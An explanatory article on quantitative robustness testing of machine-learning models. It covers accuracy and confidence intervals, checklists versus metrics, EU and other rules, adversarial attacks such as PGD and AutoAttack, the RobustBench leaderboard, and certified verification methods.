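# Quantitative robustness testing of machine-learning models: metrics, coverage and what they do not show

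## What a quantitative robustness test is, and how it differs from a checklist

Robustness testing measures how well a machine-learning model keeps working when its inputs change. A machine-learning model is a program trained on examples. Developers give it many inputs, such as photographs of road signs, together with the right answers, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs mostly match. They then check whether the model works on other inputs by running it on a test set, which played no part in training and usually has known correct answers. The simplest score is accuracy, the share of the test set that the model gets right.

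That score holds for inputs that resemble the test set. On the road, a sign-reading model will also encounter fog, graffiti, a cheaper camera, and perhaps tape stuck on a sign to fool it. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, call a model robust if its performance stays within a permitted tolerance when its inputs change within a stated range. Testers have to specify both the range and the tolerance for this definition to be useful. The tolerance depends on the use. A hospital can accept far less loss of accuracy in a model that supports clinical decisions than an email provider can in a spam filter. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on European standards for AI, similarly separates robustness "of what" from robustness "to what". The "to what" matters because a model can cope with blur and fail in fog, and the "of what" matters because it can still detect signs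 in fog while misreading the speed limits on them.

### The five parts of a test

A quantitative robustness test has five parts, and a reader who cannot identify all of them cannot interpret the score. For a test of the sign-reader in fog they might be these:

1. A source of inputs. The testers draw 1,000 photographs at random from those that a fleet of cars took last year.
2. A change to those inputs. Software adds fog of a set density to each photograph. A controlled change that should leave the correct answer as it was is a perturbation. Fog so thick that no person could read the sign would not qualify.
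3. A rule for what counts as failure. The model fails on a photograph if its first-choice label is wrong. With a chatbot there may be no single right answer, and a grader (a person, a set of rules or another model) has to decide.
4. A way of combining the results. The testers report the share of foggy photographs that the model read correctly.
5. A statement of uncertainty, which gives the range of values that the result is compatible with.

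In some tests, the source inputs already contain the change. For example, testers who photograph signs on foggy days don't need software to add fog.

The rule for combining results can change the score a lot. Suppose the testers add fog at five densities to each of the 1,000 photographs, and at each density the model misreads 100 of them. Accuracy averaged over all 5,000 images is 90%. Suppose instead that they count a photograph as a success only if the model reads it correctly at all five densities. The score is still 90% if the model misreads the same 100 photographs each time, but it falls to 50% if the model misreads a different 100 each time. Both calculations are legitimate. The average is suited to estimating how the model performs on a typical drive, and the stricter count to checking whether some density of fog makes the model fail.

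Ben Braiek and Khomh also describe a simple summary called the robustness score, which is accuracy on the changed inputs divided by accuracy on the original, or "clean", ones. A model that correctly classifies 95% of clean photographs and 90% of foggy ones scores about 0.95. A score of 1 means the change did not lower accuracy.

### Estimand, estimate and confidence interval

Suppose the model reads 900 of the 1,000 foggy photographs correctly, which is 90%. This figure is an estimate of the quantity of interest, the estimand, which is the share the model would read correctly among all the photographs the fleet could take in such fog. Another random sample of 1,000 might have given 89% or 91.5%.

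A confidence interval puts a size on that variation. For a share *p* measured on *n* independent inputs, the usual 95% interval is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true value. The 1.96 is there because 95% of the area under a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. With *p* = 0.9 and *n* = 1,000, the standard error is about 0.0095, so the interval is 90% plus or minus about 1.9 points, or 88.1% to 91.9%. The 95% means that if many teams each drew their own thousand photographs and computed an interval this way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true value.

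The interval narrows only with the square root of *n*. A test on 100 photographs would give plus or minus 5.9 points, and halving the 1.9 takes 4,000 photographs. A test often can't distinguish models with similar scores. If a rival model scores 91% on a separate thousand photographs, the difference is one point, plus or minus about 2.6, so the results don't show which model is better. The formula is also unreliable for accuracies near 100%. For a model with no failures in 1,000 photographs, it gives an interval of zero width, as if failure were impossible, so testers who look for rare failures need other methods.

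The interval accounts only for chance in which photographs were sampled. If the software's fog differs from real fog, the test estimates accuracy in artificial fog, and adding more photographs doesn't fix this. Wrong labels in the test set also distort the estimate without widening the interval. Much of the trouble with robustness scores arises because the test estimates a different quantity from the one people have in mind.

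### Checklists and measurements

A checklist records whether somebody followed a process, whereas a quantitative robustness test measures how the model behaved. *Article 15*, a guide by the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS to one provision of European AI law, turns that provision into yes-or-no items. One item is whether an organisation has completed and recorded its robustness test reports. An organisation can answer "yes" whether its model reads 95% of signs in fog or 60%.

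In *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments*, IBM researchers Piorkowski, Hind and Richards (2022) call an assessment quantitative if it computes well-defined metrics in an objective, standardised way, and qualitative if it can't be meaningfully reduced to numbers. A checklist is one narrow kind of qualitative assessment, and a long interview with the developers is another. They start from the case of a company that gets a model from a vendor, or by buying another firm, and may have no record of how it was built and no access to the people who built it. Like a home inspector, the company has to judge the model as it stands. It can still measure the model, because measurement strictly requires only the ability to send inputs and look at the outputs.

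Piorkowski and colleagues say that a metric should have five properties. It should be reliable, meaning that it gives the same value for an unchanged system whoever measures it; if the computation involves chance, testers should repeat it and report the average and the spread. It should be valid, meaning that it measures what testers want to know. It should be significant, so that a difference in score between two models reflects a real difference in risk. It should be applicable to different types of model, so that a decision tree and a neural network can be compared. And it should be monotonic, meaning that the score improves when a model improves on the risk in question.

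These requirements are harder to meet than they look. The robustness score above fails the last one if the risk that matters is misreading a sign in fog. A model that reads 80% of clean photographs and 72% of foggy ones correctly scores 0.90. If retraining raises those accuracies to 95% and 80%, the model makes fewer mistakes in fog, but its score drops to 0.84 because its accuracy on clean photographs rose more. Testers can avoid this problem by reporting both accuracies instead of their ratio.

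A sound metric still needs a threshold before anyone can act on it, and Piorkowski and colleagues think few thresholds would apply everywhere. Doctors can treat a blood sugar level under 140 mg/dL as normal, but most thresholds depend on context, as speed limits depend on the road. A business might accept a weaker fraud detector if fraud costs it little.

Combining several metrics into a summary score requires deciding how much each counts and what to do when they conflict, and there are more than 70 metrics for fairness alone. The single score can then hide the result that matters most. Caveats also get lost when scores are repeated, as when newspapers report that a candidate is ahead in the polls even though the gap is within the margin of error. The three researchers leave a deeper conflict unresolved. Comparing two models requires using the same metrics for both, but the metrics should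 suit each model's use. Fairness between people is irrelevant to a model that predicts manufacturing defects, and a model behind a company firewall is less exposed to attackers.

They conclude that organisations should do both kinds of assessment, much as a doctor asks how a patient feels and also orders a blood test. An odd result from either one can suggest what to check with the other.

### What checklists reach and metrics do not

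Checklists are more useful than critics of "box-ticking" tend to allow, because safety depends partly on facts about a company that testing its model cannot reveal, such as whether anyone there is responsible for a risk. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the kind of model behind chatbots, requires providers to allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) provides a detailed checklist for doing so.

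Process records also help readers judge whether the measurements are reliable. If developers try fifty versions of a model and keep the one that does best on the test set, its measured accuracy is inflated, because they chose it partly because it happened to do well on those inputs. Readers can't tell this from the final score. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, tells developers not to use test data to choose a model's settings, according to Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides To Support Compliance*. An outsider can usually check whether they followed this advice only from the development records. Piorkowski and colleagues concede that an open-ended review can also find problems that a fixed suite of tests would miss.

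Qualitative assessment is weak because it relies on judgement under pressure. Usually a company team rates each risk for likelihood and impact, and Murphy and Matthews (2026), in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, argue that these ratings rest mainly on intuition. Teams also have a motive to rate low, since a high rating can delay the release. Murphy and Matthews propose using a list of 64 observable factors, so that instead of estimating how likely a biased outcome is, a team would answer whether anyone has tested for bias, how diverse the affected population is, and how often such incidents have happened before. This improves on guessing, but some of the factors are still checklist items. Knowing whether a team has tested for bias, for example, is less useful than knowing the result of the test.

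### What the rules ask for

None of the main rules and frameworks sets a numerical threshold for robustness, though the European Union's AI Act comes closest. The Act places duties on high-risk systems, such as those used for exam scoring, CV sorting, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. The official text on the Commission's *Article 15* page requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout a system's life. Providers must declare accuracy levels and the metrics used in the instructions for use, but the article does not require them to declare a robustness figure. Separate provisions require systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and to resist outsiders who try to manipulate them, including with inputs designed to cause a mistake.

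The Act's rules on risk management do require thresholds. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, providers must test high-risk systems before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. The law does not specify the numbers, so the provider must set them before testing. Two companies selling similar products could lawfully choose different ones if each could defend its choice as appropriate.

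None of this is binding yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules, including Articles 9 and 15. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. Lawmakers cited the late arrival of technical standards as part of the reason. The new dates are fixed, however, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies not to count on another extension if the standards are delayed again.

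Those standards matter because they could specify what "appropriate" means. Once the Official Journal lists a harmonised standard, authorities presume that a provider who follows it complies with the matching part of the law, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. The first to be listed was EN 18286, a process standard on quality management. The Commission announced the listing in October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The standard on robustness is much further behind. Work on it started on 4 August 2026, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, the project page of the German standards body DIN. In November 2025, *Lost in Vagueness* had criticised the planned standards for aiming to cover every sector at once and for lacking detail on which tests and metrics suit which use.

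The international series on the robustness of neural networks, the layered models behind most current AI, is ISO/IEC 24029. Part 1, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (ISO/IEC, 2021), is an overview published as a technical report, which provides information but sets no requirements. Part 2 covers formal methods, which use mathematical proof. Part 3, on statistical methods, was still a draft in March 2026, and its stated scope is methodology. The series covers how to assess robustness, not what score a model needs to pass.

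In the United States, the main reference is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Piorkowski and colleagues, who worked from an early draft, describe it as a process for managing risk that NIST did not intend as a checklist for certifying compliance. Murphy and Matthews, writing four years later, still describe NIST's guidance, which sets no threshold, as flexible and dependent on context.

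Singapore's AI Verify, which the government launched as a pilot in 2022, is closer to a real measurement. The toolkit tests fairness, explainability and adversarial robustness (robustness to deliberate attack), but it came without a pass mark. Piorkowski and colleagues expected it to teach regulators which metrics are useful. New York City's law on automated hiring tools similarly requires an independent bias audit and publication of the results but sets no figure that employers must meet. The three researchers contrast these approaches with US law on refrigerators, which caps energy use in kilowatt-hours per year according to capacity. The labels, test procedures and limits for refrigerators took decades to reach their present form.

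## Worst-case tests: searching for small changes that cause errors

In the fog example, the testers chose a change in advance and applied it to every photograph. In a worst-case test, for each photograph, software searches among the changes below a size limit for one that makes the model give a wrong label. Researchers call this search an attack, whether or not anyone means harm, and they call an image it finds an adversarial example. To a person, the image usually looks the same as the original.

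These attacks sharply reduce the accuracy of ordinary models. CIFAR-10 is a standard test set of 10,000 tiny colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. RobustBench, a public ranking of image classifiers, lists an ordinary model that labels 94.78% of these photographs correctly. Its accuracy falls to 0.0% under an attack that can shift each colour value by up to about 3% of its range.

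### Robust accuracy

Write *f*(*x*) for the label that the model gives to image *x*, *y* for the correct label, and δ (delta) for a change added to the image. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, start from an image that the model labels correctly. They call *x* + δ an adversarial example if its label is wrong, the size of δ is at most a limit ε (epsilon), and *x* + δ is still a valid image, with no value darker than black or brighter than white. Robust accuracy on a test set of *n* images is then

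robust accuracy(ε) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of **1**[*f*(*x*ᵢ + δ) = *y*ᵢ]

The bracketed term equals 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong. Because the formula takes the minimum, an image scores 1 only if the model stays right for every permitted change. This extends the strict count in the fog example from five densities to every change within the limit. Leaving the image unchanged is also permitted, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

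Researchers mostly define the size ‖δ‖ in one of two ways. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. Each value has 256 levels, from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. The L-infinity size is the largest change to any single value. Under the usual limit of 8/255, a value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108, and all 3,072 values can change at once. The L2 size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and its usual limit is 0.5. An attacker can reach this limit by changing a single value from 100 to about 228, which is about 16 times the change that the L-infinity limit permits. If the attacker instead changes every value equally, each can move by only about 2.3 levels.

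A model's score under one limit is little evidence of its robustness under another. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, note that training a model only on L-infinity adversarial examples gives it limited protection against changes measured in other ways. Testers have to state the threat model, which consists of the measure, the limit and what the attacker knows. Most tests assume a white-box attacker, who has full access to the model's internals, rather than a black-box attacker, who can only send inputs and look at the outputs.

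### Projected gradient descent

With 17 permitted levels for each of 3,072 values, nobody can try every combination. The most popular search method, projected gradient descent (PGD), climbs towards an error instead. It uses the loss, a number that grows as the model's probability for the correct label falls, and the gradient, which gives for each colour value the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that value rose slightly. The attack runs as follows:

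1. Start from the original image plus a small random change within the limit.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every value by a fixed step α in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. Pull any value that has left the permitted range back to its edge. This is the "projection".
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds, and check whether the label is now wrong.

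As a formula, with Π for the projection, one round is

*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π(*x*ₜ + α · sign(∇L(*f*(*x*ₜ), *y*)))

For example, a colour value might start at 100, with a limit of 8 and a step of 2. If the random start puts it at 103 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, it goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts to 108. The other 3,071 values in the image move at the same time. In a typical recent set-up, Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, used 20 rounds, a step of a quarter of ε and three random starts, and counted an image as a failure if any start produced an error.

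PGD takes little compute, but it can miss many errors. Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step size, the result depends heavily on the step chosen. They also found that the loss flattens out after a few rounds, so running many rounds does not show that an attack is strong. The usual loss function, cross-entropy, can also stall the search. If the model gives its answer a probability very close to 1, the computer rounds the gradient to zero, leaving the search without a direction. Multiplying all of a model's output scores by a large constant causes this without changing any of its predicted labels. Croce and Hein tested the reverse on one published defence. Almost every entry of its gradient was zero and PGD achieved little, but after they divided the scores by a constant, the same attack gave a much more accurate result.

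### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a bundle of four attacks with fixed settings, so that nobody has to tune it for each model:

- The first is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with a step of 2ε and pauses at checkpoints. If fewer than three quarters of the recent rounds raised the loss, or the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step and resumes from the best image so far. It runs for 100 rounds on the cross-entropy loss.
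- The second uses the same step rule with a new loss, the difference of logits ratio. This takes the gap between the scores of the correct label and the best wrong label and divides it by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by a constant leaves the ratio as it was, so overconfidence no longer hides the gradient. The attack runs nine times, each time with a variant of this loss that steers towards a different wrong label.
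- The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that leads to a wrong label, and also takes nine wrong labels in turn.
- Square Attack uses no gradient. It makes random changes, keeps the ones that help, and stops after 5,000 queries to the model.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks in the bundle fail on it. Croce and Hein ran the bundle on 49 models from recent papers and measured lower robust accuracy than published for 48 of them. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The bundle needs varied attacks because a single attack can miss a weakness that another finds. For one CIFAR-10 defence with a published robust accuracy of 31.4%, the first attack alone left accuracy at 89.48%, and the second reduced it to 0.00%.

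AutoAttack remains a popular standard. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity to fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and a mix of attacks.

### Curves instead of single points

The two PGD variants and Square Attack are fixed-budget attacks, in which the tester sets ε and the attack searches for an error within that limit. FAB is a minimum-norm attack, which returns the size of the smallest change it found that causes an error on each image. Suppose these distances for five images are 0 (the model was already wrong), 2, 5, 9 and 20, in units of 1/255. Robust accuracy is then 80% at ε = 0, 60% at ε = 4, 40% at ε = 8 and zero from ε = 20 onwards.

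Plotted against ε, these values form a robustness curve, which starts at clean accuracy and cannot rise as ε grows. The curve is more informative than a single point because the choice of ε is partly arbitrary, and a model that is more accurate than another at 4/255 can be less accurate at 8/255. Curves also reveal broken attacks. With no size limit, an attacker could replace a cat with a picture of a ship, so a curve that levels off above zero means that the attack has missed errors that must exist.

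### Why the score is only an upper bound

A successful attack is conclusive, because anyone can run the model on the changed image and see the wrong label. If the attack fails, there may be no such image, or the search may have missed it, and the test does not show which. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Athalye and colleagues note that one successful attack breaks a defence, whereas its author must show that no attack can succeed.

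A stronger attack can lower the upper bound on a model's robust accuracy, as the example code in RobustBench's instructions shows. On 50 images, PGD leaves one model with a robust accuracy of 58%, while the first of AutoAttack's four components, run alone, finds errors on two more images and leaves it with 54%. AutoAttack can miss errors too. In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) ran automatically assembled combinations of attacks on 45 leading defences from RobustBench and found a lower robust accuracy than anyone had before for 29 of them.

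A confidence interval does not account for errors that the attack missed. For a robust accuracy of 73.71% on 10,000 images, the interval is plus or minus 0.9 points, but missed errors can only raise the score, and no formula gives the size of that effect. Only a mathematical proof can supply a lower bound on the true robust accuracy. RobustBench lists one model with a proved robust accuracy of 32.24% and a robust accuracy under attack of 32.64%, so the true value must lie between the two.

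### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

Accuracy under a PGD attack is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, and the bound is loosest when a defence spoils the gradient that PGD follows. In gradient masking, the defence flattens the gradient in places, so PGD stops early. It then misses adversarial examples that still exist close to the original image, and the model gets an excellent score despite them.

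Athalye and colleagues found three ways defences mask gradients. Some include an operation with no usable gradient, such as rounding. Others add randomness, so the gradient differs on each run. A third group passes the image through so many repeated computations that the gradient becomes vanishingly small or extremely large. For the first kind, they devised Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which runs the defended model unchanged but replaces that operation with a similar smooth one when computing the gradient. For randomised defences, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. Of the nine defences they examined from those accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, seven relied on masked gradients. The new attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially. Four, tested on their own, fell to 0% accuracy.

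They also wrote that masking is likely if a one-step attack beats an iterative one, if a black-box attack beats a white-box one, if random sampling finds errors that PGD misses, if a larger ε does not produce more errors, or if an attack with no size limit fails on some images. A black-box attack beat white-box ones on one RobustBench entry, a network that keeps only the strongest signals in each layer. Its published robust accuracy was 52.4%. In Croce and Hein's test, the two PGD variants lowered it to 39.99% and 32.34%, while Square Attack, which has no access to the gradient, lowered it to 20.44%. All four attacks together lowered it to 18.50%, and a later run with 30 restarts of Square Attack lowered it to 7.40%.

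The absence of these signs is weaker evidence than their presence. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found that researchers had begun to treat the absence of all five as proof that a defence was sound. They studied defences that inject random noise and concluded that the five signs do not cover every case of masking.

The stronger safeguard is an adaptive attack, which a person designs for a particular defence, but these attacks often miss weaknesses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke 13 published defences whose inventors had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy worked on all 13, and they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. That counts against relying on a fully automatic test like AutoAttack, although Croce and Hein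 offered it only as the minimum that any new defence should face. Inventors also have little incentive to keep looking for an attack that breaks their own defence, which is a good argument for having outsiders do it.

### The same attack in different software

Testers usually take attacks from a software library, and the choice of library can matter as much as the choice of attack. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine networks, with a budget of 2,000 passes through the network per image for each implementation.

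Their score, optimality, builds on the robustness curve. For each image they took the smallest successful change that any implementation had found, and these distances gave a best-known curve. The closer an attack's own curve comes to it, the higher the score. With *B* for the area of a box whose height is the clean accuracy and whose width is the ε at which the best-known curve reaches zero,

optimality = (*B* − area under the attack's curve) / (*B* − area under the best-known curve)

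A score of 100% means the attack matched the best-known result on every image, and 0% means it found nothing within the box. The researchers averaged the scores over the networks, and no attack reached 100%.

On CIFAR-10, the PGD variant from AutoAttack scored 90.9% in its inventors' code and 26% in a library called ART for changes measured by L1, a third size measure that adds up the absolute changes. The gap arose because ART by default restarted the search five times and the original code once, and the extra restarts used up the budget before the search got to smaller changes. Without the budget cap the gap might well be narrower, and for L-infinity changes it was smaller, at 97.5% against 77.5%. On ImageNet, a set of larger photographs, the inventors' code scored lower than another library's version for L-infinity changes, at 39.1% against 97%, because the two used different loss functions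 by default. The team also found five programming errors in the libraries, some of which made attacks crash.

A weak implementation of an attack makes a model look more robust than it is, and the test report may show nothing unusual. Robust accuracy is hard to interpret unless the testers name the attack and the library, version and settings they used.

### The RobustBench leaderboard

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues created *RobustBench*, a common ranking, because the resulting numbers were not comparable. They run AutoAttack on every entry, flag results that look unreliable, and invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks. For each model they list the accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy anyone has reached, which they call the best known robust accuracy. The top-ranked models all use adversarial training, in which developers run an attack such as PGD during training and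 train the model to label the changed images correctly.

The top-ranked model on CIFAR-10 comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) and was trained with 300 million synthetic images. A 2023 model by Wang and colleagues leads on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. *MeanSparse* (2024), which ranks second on both lists, adds an operation that blocks small variations in the internal signals of an already trained model. All figures in the table are for L-infinity changes of up to 8/255.

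| Test set | Model | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | *MeanSparse*, added to the model above | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary model, no defence | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Wang and colleagues | 75.22% | 42.67% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-100 | *MeanSparse*, added to the model above | 75.13% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

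Under AutoAttack alone, *MeanSparse* would rank first on both lists. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 44.78%, about two points above that of the underlying model. The figure fell to 42.25% under an attack, later recorded by RobustBench, that combined AutoAttack's PGD variants with BPDA, which works around operations that spoil the gradient. The entire gain disappeared on both test sets. *MeanSparse* had also reported an adaptive attack, which was stronger than plain PGD in experiments on a smaller network, but described the remaining improvement as still significant.

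Despite this correction, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still calls the *MeanSparse* entry the most robust CIFAR-10 model, based on the 75.28%. The paper examines how much clean accuracy robust models lose, which the leaderboard tends to understate. Compared with the ordinary model in the table, the CIFAR-10 leader seems to lose about one point. However, the best undefended CIFAR-10 models reach 99.50%, and the ten most robust ones average 5.85 points less. On CIFAR-100 the gap is 21.21 points. Part of the gap arises because the undefended record-holders use stronger architectures, but Bunzel still finds a mean gap of about 14 points on CIFAR-100 for the models he could match exactly.

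### Do small pixel changes matter?

A common objection is that deployed systems seldom fail this way. A sign-reader meets fog, dirt and unfamiliar signs every day, but hardly ever someone who has its internal numbers and can edit individual pixels. Robust accuracy could still stand in for performance under ordinary variation if the two moved together, but one can improve while the other gets worse. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) measured 326 image models on nine qualities, scoring adversarial robustness separately from robustness to ordinary corruption. Training on a larger dataset made models better at handling corrupted images, but it made adversarial robustness worse in Transformers, one of the two main network designs compared.

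Bartoldson and colleagues have a different objection, that the size limit allows changes that alter the correct answer. Three members of their team and GPT-4 reviewed the 2,629 attacked photographs that their leading model misclassified, and by their criteria 727 no longer showed the labelled object. Some were unrecognisable, and others plainly showed something else. Excluding these 727 images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. They estimate that people would score about 90% on the full attacked test set. The panel was small, but the finding is evidence against treating 100% as the target.

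Defenders of the test reply first that some systems do face attackers. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) give the example of malware writers who modify their code until a detector classifies it as legitimate, and they cite the robustness and cybersecurity requirements of the EU's AI Act. This is a good argument for searching for worst cases, but a weaker one for the 8/255 limit, since malware writers have no reason to keep their changes small in that sense.

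The second reply is that pixel-level robustness brings other benefits. RobustBench's FAQ cites work on transfer to new tasks, interpretability and resistance to kinds of change not seen in training. Hesse and colleagues offer some support, since they found that adversarially trained models did better on sketches, silhouettes and other unfamiliar styles. But they divide each score by clean accuracy, which adversarial training lowers, so part of the improvement may come from the smaller denominator.

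Bartoldson and colleagues criticize the size limit but defend the problem as a test case. CIFAR-10 is a toy dataset and the permitted changes are tiny, yet the best model still fails on about a quarter of the images. They estimate that matching human performance by scale alone would take about 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 high-end chips. They argue that if researchers can't make a model reliable under these conditions, protecting much larger models from attackers with more freedom may be impractical.

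## Certified robustness: proving that no small change causes an error

Attacks can miss errors even on small networks. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) ran PGD on an image of a handwritten eight for 200 rounds from ten random starts. The network still classified the worst image they found as an eight. An exhaustive search then found an altered image, within the same limit on changes, that the network classified as a two.

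A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated limit alters the model's answer on a given image, and a verifier is software that looks for such proofs. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model labels correctly and for which a verifier has found a proof. A verifier may fail to find a proof for some images on which the model is robust, so certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

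To see how the two bounds arise, let the margin be the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. The model is robust on image *x* if

min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of margin(*x* + δ) > 0

An attack tries only some of the allowed changes, so the lowest margin it finds is at or above the true minimum. A verifier computes a lower bound on the true minimum. If that bound is positive, no allowed change can cause an error, and the image is certified.

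### Interval bound propagation

The simplest way to get such a number is interval bound propagation, which passes ranges of values through the network instead of single values. A network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, and many then apply a function such as relu, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. The method runs as follows:

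1. Give each colour value its permitted range, such as 92 to 108.
2. For each weighted sum, work out the smallest and largest totals that the incoming ranges allow.
3. For relu, apply the function to both ends of the range, so that −3 to 5 becomes 0 to 5.
4. At the last layer, subtract the highest possible score of each wrong label from the lowest possible score of the correct one. If every result is positive, the image has a certificate.

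According to Gowal and colleagues, this takes about as much computation as running the network twice. But the ranges can be far too wide. Consider a toy network with one input *x*, two neurons that both compute relu(*x*), and an output that subtracts the second neuron from the first. The output is always 0. For *x* between −1 and 1, each neuron ranges from 0 to 1, so the method calculates a minimum output of 0 − 1 = −1 and a maximum of 1 − 0 = 1.

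The output can't be 1, because that would require *x* to be 1 for one neuron and 0 or less for the other. The method ignores the fact that both neurons receive the same *x*. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) defines the method so that whenever a network copies a value, the copies are treated as independent. The computed range always contains every output the network can produce, so any certificate is valid, but failing to get one is only weak evidence that the model isn't robust. If the toy model's answer is correct whenever its output is above −0.2, the model is robust, but the method can't prove it.

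Mirman and colleagues also proved that better network design cannot remove the problem entirely. They constructed a dataset of three points on a line and showed that, for every ReLU network that classifies the points correctly, interval analysis cannot prove some true robustness claim. Yet a network with only one hidden layer can be robust on such points.

Developers can reduce the looseness through certified training, which adds the interval bound to the loss so that training favours networks with tight ranges. Gowal and colleagues used this method to raise the best certified accuracy for a single network on CIFAR-10 from 21.78% to 32.04%, for perturbations of up to 8/255.

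### Tighter bounds and branching

One fix is to bound each neuron with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. Between −1 and 1, relu(*x*) lies between the lines *x*/2 and (*x* + 1)/2. The toy network's output is therefore at most (*x* + 1)/2 − *x*/2 = 1/2, and by the same reasoning at least −1/2. The range is half as wide because the *x* terms cancel. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) concludes that, for functions of a single input, bounds of this general type have no fundamental limit.

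The lines alone don't prove the toy claim, which needs a bound of −0.2. Branching completes the proof by splitting the inputs at zero and treating the halves separately. For negative *x*, both neurons output 0, so their difference is 0. For positive *x*, both output exactly *x*, so the lines fit perfectly and the difference is *x* − *x* = 0. With intervals alone, the positive half would still give −1 to 1, and the verifier would have to cut that half into six pieces.

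Verifiers that combine bounds with branching are complete, meaning that with unlimited time they either prove the claim or find a counterexample. This can take very long because any neuron whose input could be positive or negative may need a split, and 30 such neurons allow more than a billion combinations. A verifier can drop a branch as soon as the bounds prove it, which often saves most of the work. But Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, note that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Verifying the CIFAR-10 networks they selected from one training method took 1,585 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. A limit of 100 seconds cut this to 227 hours, and the same networks still ranked highest.

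### What current verifiers can handle

The best evidence on this comes from an annual competition, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The organisers run every tool on cloud machines of equal cost. The 2026 main track had 3,373 problems, each with a network, a property to prove or refute, and a time limit. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earned 10 points, and a wrong answer lost 150.

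The winner, α,β-CROWN, tightens line bounds by adjusting their slopes, and also branches. It settled 3,164 problems, or 93.8%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

The 93.8% is an average over very unequal problems, nearly a third of which involve sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts).

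| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per problem | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifiers, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| Image classifier, Tiny ImageNet | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 177 of 200 |
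| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

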